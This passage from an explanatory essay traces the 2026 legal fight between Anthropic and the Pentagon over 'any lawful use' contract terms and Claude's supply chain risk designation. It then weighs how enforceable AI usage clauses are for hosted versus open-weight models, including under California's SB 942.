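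In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

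Each side had a reasonable concern. Anthropic did not want to supply a system for uses it considered dangerous, even if they were lawful. The department did not want a private company deciding which lawful operations its software could support, and it feared that Anthropic could enforce its view through the product. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That same control over the product lets an operator enforce its terms without going to court.

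The government had made two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

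On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

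Neither court was deciding whether Anthropic could enforce its two limits against a customer that broke them. Anthropic kept its terms by giving up the customer, and the government then made the refusal cost far more than the lost contract. The limits can keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but they do not stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model or running an open-weight one.

### Seeing the use and stopping the service

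A usage clause works best when the provider can see what the customer is doing and stop the service. Suppose a hosted model's terms forbid imitating a real person without consent, and a man uses the model to copy our singer's voice. The provider can spot the upload, block the result and close his account that day, whether or not a court would enforce the clause.

If a user runs an open-weight model at home in breach of its licence, the developer will probably never find out. If it did, it would have to identify the user, prove that they had accepted the licence, overcome the preemption argument and show that it had suffered a loss, and even if it won, the user would still have the model on their computer.

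California's SB 942, the law on marking generated content, relies partly on licences. A company that licenses its generator must require the licensee to keep the hidden marks working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled them. Revocation is a real threat to a business that uses the model through the company's servers. If the business has downloaded the model, revocation depends on a kind of licence that Henderson and Lemley doubt a court would enforce. They recommend that legislators ban harmful uses directly, because a statute also binds people who never agreed to a company's terms.
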